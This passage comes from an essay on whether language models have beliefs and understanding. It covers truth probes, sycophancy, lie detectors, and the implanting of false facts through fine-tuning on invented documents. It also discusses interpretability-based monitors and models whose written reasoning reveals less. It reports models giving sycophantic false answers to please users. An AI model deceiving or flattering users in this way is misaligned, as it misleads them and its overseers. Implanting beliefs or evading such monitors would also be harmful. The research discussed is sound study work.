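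The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two other sets. In the first, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. In the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement would go against what the user expected, and they counted true statements as the lies. On this second set, a probe that followed literal truth would score near 0 and one that followed the user's expectations would score near 1, so a score of about 0.55 means that the probes did neither consistently.

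Yet when Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets together, it worked well on all of them. They concluded that models have truth directions ranging from those common to all subjects to those specific to one. A probe trained on a single subject picks up a mixture of general and specific directions.

They then tested whether a smaller Llama model uses these directions. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a subject-specific direction raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Even the subject-specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured and did little to turn wrong answers into right ones.

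Neither kind of direction seems to meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The general direction is accurate and uniform, but the model doesn't seem to use it to answer questions. The model makes some use of the specific directions, but they aren't uniform. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, which a probe can find even though no process in the network responds to the sum. However, the questions were all factual, which favoured the specific directions, and the general direction also included whatever distinguishes sycophantic answers. The general direction might do better in a test with many kinds of questions.

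### The same model before and after post-training

If feedback gives states the function of fitting the facts, comparing a base model with its post-trained version should be informative. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du 2025) makes this comparison for several families of models. The truth direction was very similar before and after post-training, and a direction taken from one version could steer the other. Post-training did not change where factual knowledge was stored, though it adapted existing representations and added some new ones. The direction that marks a refusal to answer did differ between the two versions, which shows that the method can detect a change.

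Pre-training had therefore already produced the marker for ordinary facts. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that only feedback can make a network distinguish truth from falsehood. It is less of a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, because on their theory feedback could give an existing direction a new function without changing the direction itself. On that theory, though, the similarity is also no evidence that the function did change.

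Ying and colleagues found that truth probes did worse after post-training on sycophantic answers, which please the user but are false. Probes trained on four of their types of truth scored 0.74 on these answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. They think this may help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. If the network no longer represents an agreeable wrong answer the way it represents other falsehoods, whatever normally discourages falsehoods may not discourage that one.

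Another explanation is that the model came to believe the user's answer, in which case it wasn't lying and a probe for falsehood should find nothing. The user in these tests claimed something like a doctorate in mathematics, and deferring to an expert can be sensible. A probe trained on the sycophantic cases themselves identified them almost perfectly, so something in the network distinguishes them, but it may only reflect that the model deferred to the user. Repeating the test with users who give a wrong answer and claim no credentials would help to separate the two explanations.

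These studies compared finished models, whose post-training combined several methods and datasets. A more direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, rewarding one according to an accurate answer key and the other according to a key that includes a common misconception. If the copies' truth directions then differed on that subject, and on related questions that neither key covered, researchers could at least attribute the difference to the answers each copy was rewarded for.

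### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues come close to this in *Believe It or Not* (2025), although they used documents instead of rewards to teach models false facts. They then measured how deeply the models held those facts.

The researchers tested the implanted false fact in three ways. First, they checked whether it carried over to related questions, including some several steps of reasoning away. For example, if the false fact were that Kraków is the capital of Poland, a model that had only learned to repeat it would still give the distance to Warsaw when asked how far a member of parliament from Gdańsk has to travel to vote. Second, they checked whether the model kept asserting the fact when challenged or told to examine its own answer. Third, they used probes to check whether the network represented the false fact in the same way as facts it had already learned.

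Fine-tuning on many invented documents, written by a language model, that took a falsehood for granted often implanted it deeply. Stating the falsehood in the prompt did not, and neither did directly editing the weights that seemed to store the original fact. Falsehoods implanted by fine-tuning behaved much like real knowledge on all three measures, except when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world. These were less stable, and probes could distinguish them from what the models had learned in the ordinary way.

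This helps to answer the complaint that truth probes only detect true sentences. If a probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, it is tracking something about the model that can differ from the facts, as a belief can. Davidson would also have expected the failures, since it is hard to attribute a belief to anyone when it conflicts with too many of their other beliefs.

But the models learned from the documents by the same method as in pre-training, with no reward for accuracy. Training that favours whatever is in the text was therefore enough to produce a state that passes tests for belief. Someone who accepts the argument from post-training can say that the marker already had the function of fitting the facts and that the documents caused it to fail, as a pellet causes a frog to snap at something that isn't food. A sceptic can say that the marker was only ever about what is taken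 for granted in texts, and that it worked as it should. The three measures would give the same results on either view.

### Degrees of belief

Researchers often report how confident a model is. In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street say they think scientists usually mean these reports literally, and that models may well have credences, or degrees of belief, although the evidence is inconclusive. Their main concern is that the usual methods might not detect credences even if models have them, in which case most published figures would be false.

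Those methods can disagree. Suppose a model says it is 95 per cent sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia. When researchers ask it to name the capital 20 times, it answers "Canberra" 16 times, which suggests 80 per cent. It gives "Canberra" a 60 per cent probability of being the first token of its answer. Each figure could reflect something other than confidence. People who write "I'm 95 per cent sure" are seldom reporting a calculation, and the model may have picked up the phrase from them. The spread of repeated answers depends on a setting that controls how randomly the program chooses tokens. The token probability is lower if the model might begin with "The capital is", which has nothing to do with doubt about Canberra.

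The formula that Hofweber and colleagues proposed avoids the last problem, but it can't detect when a model's answers contradict its beliefs. Probes might detect that. They also return a number between 0 and 1, but this is the probe's estimate of how likely the label "true" is, given the model's internal activity. A probe could return 0.7 because the model is unsure, or because the probe is poor at reading a model that is certain.

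Developers could reward a model's forecasts using the same scoring rule used to pay people for honest forecasts. This might make the model's stated confidence match how often it is right, which would be useful in itself. But while payment gives people a reason to reveal a degree of belief they already have, the reward in training changes the model. Even if its stated confidence matches its accuracy afterwards, we can't infer what its credence was before training, or whether it had one.

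### What a good probe would leave open

A marker that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions might still mark something other than truth. Researchers train and test probes on sentences whose truth is settled, and for nearly all such sentences, "true" coincides with "believed by most Westerners", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". Testing a probe on popular misconceptions can rule out the first of these alternatives. If the probe marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false even though the claim appears often in the model's training data, it isn't simply following what people say.

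Researchers cannot as easily rule out that a probe tracks expert opinion rather than truth, because their labels come from expert opinion. A probe trained on those labels learns to reproduce what the labellers believe, just as a reward model learns what raters prefer. The difference between expert opinion and truth matters most for contested questions in economics or about the future, where people would most like to know what a model thinks and nobody can check the probe.

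Another possibility is that the marker shows which sentences a careful writer would be likely to assert. In a model trained on encyclopaedias and textbooks, such a marker would be an excellent guide to truth, and it would be coherent because careful writers avoid contradicting themselves. This explanation also fits the implanted facts, since the invented documents were presumably written as if by knowledgeable people. To test whether the marker tracks truth or what careful writers would assert, researchers would need cases where careful writers are wrong and the model has enough other evidence to work out the right answer.

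No probe can show what a state is for, since Swamp LLM would give the same readings as its trained twin. Evidence about selected functions has to come from the history of training. Landau and Keren also question whether it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any particular task. If it doesn't, a probe that reads activity without specifying the task leaves out something that helps determine what the state represents.

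The missing history matters less on the account Yetman defends, because probes combined with interventions can test that account's conditions directly. By that standard, there is already fairly good evidence that some states represent facts about cities, whatever training selected them for.

### What these methods can do in late 2026

All these tests rely on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and two leading groups have lowered their ambitions for it. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to fully explain how networks work to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about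 18 months.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to find out why a model did something. This writing is becoming less revealing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tests of a model's internal activity have therefore become more urgent, because investigators increasingly need them to learn what a model was "thinking" when it broke a rule.

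One tool for this is the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the network into words. It estimates how small changes in that activity would affect the model's output, averaging over many positions in many texts. Some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity, discards the groups that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. It more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For example, if someone asks which river flows through the capital of Poland, the lens might show "Warsaw" before the model has written anything. That would be evidence that the model is using the idea of Warsaw, but the word alone wouldn't show whether it takes Warsaw to be the capital or is considering it as one candidate.

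Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Based on their work with probes, Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on as many kinds of falsehood as possible, but they also warn that a new kind of deception may still go undetected.

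## Tests of understanding

A perfect lie detector would show what a model takes to be true, but not whether it understands why. A pupil can believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia and have no idea why. Suppose her teacher explains that Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital, and that politicians chose a site between them as a compromise. She now has a true belief about the reason, but she may only have memorised another sentence. A pupil who understands the reason can say what would probably have happened if Melbourne had been a small town, and can make a good guess at why Canada's capital is Ottawa rather than Toronto or Montreal.

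### What understanding adds to true belief

Philosophers disagree about which part of understanding matters most. Stephen Grimm holds that understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a kind of control over the reasons for it, which lets someone follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out what follows in a similar case. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, draw on both accounts and place Catherine Elgin with Grimm among those who stress how ideas fit together. Elgin also argues that an account can give understanding without being strictly true. For example, physicists explain the pressure of a gas with a model in which molecules have no size. Philosophers who think understanding requires truth can reply that the model is right about what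 matters, which is how pressure depends on temperature and volume.

On all these views, understanding requires more than a state whose function is to fit the facts. A network could have a state that correctly registers Canberra as Australia's capital, but nothing that connects this fact to the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne that led to the choice.

Understanding a language is also different from understanding a subject. A doctor in Gdańsk may understand kidney disease but no English, while an English speaker may understand the sentence "the kidneys help to regulate blood pressure" without knowing how they do it. The Chinese Room is about language. There is good evidence that models understand grammar, at least. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as being as remote from English as the same words in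 reverse order. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study of models whose training text always had the subject right next to the verb. The models still matched verbs to subjects correctly when many words came between them. But grammar is only part of a language, since Chomsky's sentence is grammatical and makes no sense. Whether chatbots understand what sentences mean depends on the theories of content and reference. Most tests of understanding instead concern a subject, such as arithmetic, physics or poetry.

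### Changing a familiar problem

If a model solves a problem that appears in hundreds of textbooks, it may have learned the method or only the answer. Researchers try to find out which by changing the problem so that the familiar answer is wrong.

Keller and Eisenmann describe an early example, based on a test that psychologists use with children. Someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. The right answer is chocolate, because the person can't see the popcorn. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the right answer became popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test and failed the altered one, as we would expect if it had learned the usual answer without tracking what the person could see.

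But Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many such errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what transparency implies. In those cases, the models could work out what someone would believe after seeing the popcorn, but had failed to infer from "transparent" that the person would see it. The altered test had therefore also measured whether models knew that people can see into a transparent bag, so failing it was weaker evidence that they couldn't reason about beliefs than it had seemed. Millière and Buckner make the general point with a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the ability the task is supposed to reveal. A system can succeed without the competence by using a shortcut, or have the competence and fail for other reasons.

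Newer models do much better on most trick questions. *BrainBench* (2026) compared several older and newer models on about twenty kinds of trick question. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for five of these kinds.

| Kind of question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| False premise in the question | GPT-4o Mini, 7% | Claude Haiku and Opus, 100% |
| Wrong test conditions | GPT-4o, 0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93% |
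| Misleading default assumption | GPT-4o Mini, 7% | Claude Opus with reasoning, 87% |
| Unstated physical constraint | GPT-4o Mini, 0% | Claude Opus 4.6, 73% |
| Negations and exceptions | GPT-5.4 with reasoning, 47% | GPT-4o Mini, 73% |

The last row is odd because a small model from 2024 beat a much stronger one from 2026. Even where the trend is clear, we can't tell from the scores why the newer models improved. They may understand the situations better, or they may have trained on more trick questions.

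### Physics with different laws

A harder test gives the model a subject that nobody has written about. Zhang (2026) invented worlds with their own laws of motion and described what happens in them in everyday language, in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. In one, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's physics, which most textbooks mention only to criticise. The third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas.

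The test has four stages, each in a fresh session. The model reads ten to twelve observations and proposes rules that explain them. It then restates its rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, uses them to make numerical predictions about new situations, and finally checks its work for mistakes. Two language models judge every answer, and a person steps in when they disagree too often. To pass, a model must succeed at the first three stages, and in the first two worlds it must also meet a requirement about the structure of its theory.

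Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. These figures understate how much the models got right, because a trial counts as passed only if the model passes every stage. A model with a 74 per cent chance of passing each of three independent stages would pass all three about 40 per cent of the time.

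The kind of mistake is more informative than the pass rate. In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong by reverting to ordinary physics. The F = mv world gives a simple example. Suppose someone pushes a cart, starting from rest, with a steady force F for a time t. In that world the cart moves at a constant speed F/m and covers a distance Ft/m, so doubling the time doubles the distance. In our world the cart keeps speeding up and covers ½(F/m)t², so doubling the time quadruples the distance. A model that answers "four times" for the F = mv world is right that the distance increases, but it gets the amount wrong by using ordinary physics.

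This pattern fits neither full understanding nor mere recall. We would not expect a model that could only recall physics to get the direction right in a world with new laws, but a model in full control of those laws, in Hills's sense, would not keep slipping back to the old ones. People slip too. Students who have passed a physics course often still expect a moving object to stop as soon as nothing pushes it. But a careful student may catch the slip when she checks her work, whereas the models, when reviewing trials that contained an error, wrongly reported that there was none at least two-thirds of the time. All three models have since had successors, so the exact rates are already out of date.

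### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, question how much any exam can show about a model's understanding. An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, yet we trust it because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Models might misunderstand in ways that no person does, in which case a good score is weak evidence that they understand the subject.

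The argument has a simple formal version. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a proposed definition, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation f*, and let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A smallest set of questions S is a keystone if

f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply that f = f*.

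So a person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept right. A model whose interpretation lies outside H could answer all of them correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. It started with definitions, because a person who can define a concept correctly is usually taken to understand it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers checked whether it could recognise examples of the concept, produce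 one that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The "potemkin rate" is the failure rate on these tasks, doubled for recognition so that guessing, which would be right half the time, scores 1.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Range of rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 0.55 | About 28% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Produce | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
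| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

In one example, GPT-4o explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly said no.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling the error rate makes the numbers look worse and the tables harder to read. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, since 0.55 sounds like failure more than half the time, but it doesn't apply to the other two tasks. The post also denies that people who can define something can always apply it. Plenty of people, for example, can say what a sonnet is but would struggle to write one. This objection is more serious, because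 the whole argument depends on definitions being a keystone for people.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the worry that the tasks were too hard, and answered it with examples of failures that nobody who understood the concept would make. Pairing "out" with "soft" is surely one. But other wrong answers may have been less strange. Some recognition questions used posts from a Reddit group where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which posts showed which bias. A person who understood the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with them about some posts. Scores from people who had given correct definitions would show how much of the 28 or 40 per cent is peculiar to models.

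The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct recognitions as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only slightly better on further examples, which suggests that the gap doesn't come just from relying on a single question.

Their test of incoherence needs no assumption about what people can do. A model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, and later has to classify it. The score is twice the rate at which the model contradicts itself, so guessing would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, which means each contradicted itself nearly a third of the time. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.03 and 0.04, which suggests that reasoning helps. The LessWrong post calls incoherence the more interesting measure and raises the question of whether it falls as models grow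 and reason for longer.

But consistency in one test didn't carry over to another. In the other test, models that had got an exam question right wrote and answered related questions, then graded the answers. The potemkin rate was 0.66 for o3-mini and 0.50 for DeepSeek-R1. In one case, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

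All the models in the study came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, though. A correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, until someone has shown that the model can usually apply the concepts it can define.

### A theorem nobody had proved

Some of the mathematics that models produced in 2026 rules out one sceptical explanation. Zhang mentions an OpenAI model's counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published the result in May after checking it with nine outside mathematicians.

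The invariant subspace problem followed in December. An operator here is a rule that turns vectors into vectors and respects addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, a rotation about a vertical axis leaves the axis and the horizontal plane in place. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the zero vector alone and the whole space. For decades mathematicians had wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard space with infinitely many dimensions, has a nontrivial invariant subspace that is closed. The answer is no. According to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Anthropic posted a five-page paper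 on December 2, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The model can't have recalled the answer, because nobody knew it. Nor did it succeed by pleasing a reader, since a proof checker only checks whether the steps are valid. The model probably recombined techniques from the decades of papers it was trained on, as a sceptic could point out, but mathematicians do this too, and most of their work is finding a combination that solves the problem.

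Blind luck doesn't explain how a model finds a proof either. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof, then 5,000 attempts will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and a checker can throw away the failures. So a proof may show what a system can do at its best, but little about what it usually does. However, repeated attempts are this effective only if each one has a chance as high as one in a thousand. If a proof took 1,000 steps with ten possible continuations at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try, which is as infeasible as building Blockhead. To have a realistic chance, something in the model must strongly favour promising constructions.

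Whether that amounts to understanding the problem depends on what else the model can do. Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that compact operators, a well-behaved class, always have invariant subspaces, so the new construction must fail if one tries to make its operator compact. Someone who understands the proof can find the step where it would fail, explain it to a student, and say which related questions the construction might also settle. If the model could do all this, it would have the abilities Hills lists, at least for this piece of mathematics. The potemkin results are a reason to test those abilities directly instead of assuming that a model has them because it produced the proof.

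Zhang's reservation about these successes is that people set the problems. They had already stated each problem precisely, within an established theory, and had a way to check the answer. The physics test requires a model to find the theory from observations. A system might be brilliant at solving well-posed problems and mediocre at finding theories, so the results would be compatible even if they had come from the same model rather than different ones.

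This doesn't affect Searle's argument, which already assumes that the system answers perfectly. The man in the Chinese room could produce the same five pages without knowing what an operator is. But Searle's view now implies that a system can settle a famous open problem without understanding any mathematics. Those who accept this need a reason to care about understanding, since its absence doesn't show in the work.

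### Features, facts and procedures

Interpretability research can instead look for understanding in how a network produces its answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections, and propose three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet that became active in response to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. The direction reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a marker for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical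 form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, as when the bridge's feature activates one for San Francisco. It also includes keeping track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its internal record of the board. Li and colleagues trained one version on random legal games and another on games between experts, then measured how much each square's recorded state contributed to the predicted move. Only the squares that made the move legal mattered much in the version trained on random games, but distant squares also mattered in the one trained on expert games, as they do for good players. This is some evidence that the second network connects the parts of the board, which is what Grimm's account requires.

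Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon got every sum in its training set right and nearly every other sum wrong, so it had evidently memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

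The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as an angle, with 113 steps to the full circle, and to add the angles. It scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b by

score(c) = the sum over several values of k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Each k stands for a circle that turns k times as fast as the basic one. For the correct answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. The scores for 55 + 71, with k = 1 and k = 40 as examples, show that one circle isn't enough.

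| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but together they pick out 13 clearly. The network used five circles. It learned this method only when its training also penalised large weights, which put a heavy penalty on storing many memorised sums. While the network had both the memorised sums and the circles, the researchers could disable either one and measure how well it did with the other. The circle method had formed gradually before the jump in accuracy, and the jump came as the network lost its memorised sums.

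Larger models use similar methods. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study which found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 to 6, the number for June, and converts the result, 14, to February in later layers.

*Mechanistic Indicators* counts the small network as having the main features of explanatory understanding, since it compresses many facts into one rule and extends the rule to new cases. This is generous, because the network can only add. It can't explain a sum or find someone else's mistake, and on Hills's account those abilities are part of understanding why. A pocket calculator also applies a general rule to new cases, but engineers built that rule in, while the network learned its rule from examples. This shows that training can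 go beyond memorisation, but it concerns how the network got the rule, not what the network can do with it. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallised understanding, which training fixes in place, from fluid understanding, which involves finding a new rule on the spot. The circles are crystallised, while Zhang's invented worlds test something closer to the fluid kind.

### Good and bad methods in the same model

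The evidence points to a mixture of levels of understanding within each model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway in the network estimates that the answer is near 92, while another uses the last digits to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, which neither pathway could reach alone. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, which would work but isn't the method it used.

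Queloz and Beckmann call such systems polyphonic, meaning that many partly independent mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes left by earlier jurors and add their own, some expert and some foolish. On the last day, the jury has to give a single verdict.

A model can make mistakes on a task even when it contains a mechanism that does the task correctly, so a mistake does not by itself show a lack of understanding. One model has a circuit that correctly computes whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible and can outweigh it. So the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit. In another study, on balancing brackets, researchers raised accuracy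 from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent by strengthening reliable mechanisms that were already present.

A dispute over a model trained on taxi routes shows how much the two readings can differ. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on the turns that taxis take in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly always legal, but some implied impossible streets, and it did badly when forced to make detours. They concluded that it had not learned the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later examined the network's internals and report that they recovered an accurate map. They also report that, on long or unusual routes, the network represented the taxi's position on the map too weakly and sometimes activated a wrong intersection. If that holds up, the model had learned the street map but could not reliably track the taxi's position on it.

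Good performance can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Researchers trained GPT-2 to distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. But it was relying on actors' names, some of which appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. Swapping one name for another often reversed the model's classification.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding by the mechanisms that control an output. They call a set of features, connections and procedures "sound circuitry" if it mirrors the parts of a subject that matter for the task and would give reliable answers if it determined the output. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if such circuitry is activated, is correctly applied and determines the answer. The model's understanding is deeper if the circuitry is more accurate and general, and more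 consistent if the circuitry determines the output more reliably. On this account, GPT-4o's explanation of the ABAB rhyme scheme wasn't a mere façade, even though the model then wrongly wrote "soft" in a poem. Something in the model could explain the scheme and spot the error, but it had too little influence on how the model wrote poems.

That reading is more informative than "potemkin", but nobody has confirmed it for GPT-4o, and Queloz and Beckmann concede that behaviour alone can't show whether the right circuitry was missing, inactive or overridden. The reading could also make it impossible to prove that a model misunderstands, because after any failure a defender can suggest that sound circuitry exists somewhere but was overridden. The suggestion is only worth something if researchers then find the circuitry, as they did for the brackets.

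The definition requires the match between circuitry and subject to be "non-accidental", which again raises the question of whether a network's history matters. Swamp LLM's weights came about by chance, so any such match in it is accidental. Taken literally, the definition denies that Swamp LLM understands, even though it would add and diagnose exactly as well as a trained network with the same weights. Yet anyone who knew that the weights were identical would have the same reason to trust both networks.

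### Whether the doctor needs the concept

Queloz and Beckmann argue that we should keep the concept of understanding because we need it to decide when to trust a model. In their example, a model suggests an unusual diagnosis for a doctor's puzzling patient. The doctor can't tell from the model's score of 95 per cent on a medical test whether this patient is among the other 5 per cent. She also can't rely on how it did with similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, and that is what she wants to find out. So she needs to know how the model reached its answer, including whether it responded to the causes of the disease or to words that often occur together. They argue that she is then asking whether the model understands the disease, even if she doesn't use the word.

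Researchers have answered that kind of question for one case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and had it name one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms in the prompt had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activated features for its other symptoms, so the network did not get its answer directly from the words in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis of a bile duct problem.

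A sceptic can accept the example of the doctor and still object to the word "understands". We trust a thermometer because we know how it works and in what range it is accurate, without supposing that it understands heat. The doctor needs the same knowledge about the model, and can say that "its answer depends on the causes of the disease" without mentioning understanding. Queloz and Beckmann would say that this description still relies on the concept of understanding. But they also explain how the word can mislead. When we say that a colleague understands a disease, we expect her to be able to explain it, treat it and notice when someone else gets it wrong. A model may have some of these abilities without the others, so a doctor who hears that it "understands" may trust it too far. They propose revising the concept and stating for which task and range of cases it holds. That would work well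 in a technical report, but people in a busy hospital would be less likely to keep to the revised meaning.

The doctor can't carry out the inspection herself either. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that developers might one day certify, in each model's published documentation, which tasks it performs with sound circuitry. Until then, she can vary both relevant and irrelevant details of the case and see whether the diagnosis changes when it should.

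### What feedback does to understanding

Post-training could improve a model's understanding by giving better control to mechanisms that pre-training had already built, or by building new ones. In the polyphonic account's terms, the first increases hold and the second can increase depth.

Some of the best evidence for better control comes from reasoning models. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 study by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that the written reasoning of one such model consists of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and going back. The patterns of activity behind these moves were already present in the base model. The researchers trained a simple program to choose the next move and push the base model's activity toward it. This closed most of the gap between the two models.

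Training can greatly improve a model's results without giving it any new ability, by making it choose the right moves more often. Suppose a problem takes three moves, and the base model picks each one correctly 10 per cent of the time. It solves the problem once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the figure to 90 per cent, the model succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. The training method makes this kind of improvement likely, since an algorithm that rewards a model's successful attempts can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. However, this training concerned problem-solving, so we can infer less from it about the effects of human feedback on tone, helpfulness and facts.

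In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues against taking the idea of better control too far. Human feedback changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and writes new regularities into them, so it isn't the removable filter over a neutral core that many people picture. Lin is right about this, and feedback could therefore build new mechanisms in principle. But this doesn't show that it has built any, because a change in the weights might only strengthen an existing pathway. Du's comparison of models before and after post-training is more direct evidence, since it found some new representations along with many adapted ones, though a new representation needn't bring any new understanding.

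The network with the circles shows that training on correct answers can build a sound procedure from random weights. But it learned from worked sums rather than from rewards for its own attempts, and the penalty on large weights was essential. The film-review model was also trained on correct answers, but it relied on actors' names because they were nearly as good a guide as the reviews in the training data. Such training reinforces whatever produces the right answer. Whether that is a grasp of the subject or a shortcut depends on the questions, just as questions about countries like Australia were needed to distinguish "capital" from "best-known city".

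Training on human approval can also reduce how much a model's existing understanding influences its answers. This may have happened with the assistants that went along with a user who named the wrong poet. If feedback encouraged this, it increased the influence of a mechanism that produces agreement with the user.

Researchers could test whether training builds new abilities or only improves control of existing ones by using problems that a base model never solves, even in many thousands of attempts. They could reward one copy of the model for correct answers, starting with easier problems so that it has some successes to learn from, and then try to get the same results from the original base model by steering its activity. If steering worked, the training had only improved control. If no amount of steering worked, and the trained copy contained a procedure that the base model lacked, then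 rewarding true answers had added to what the model understands.
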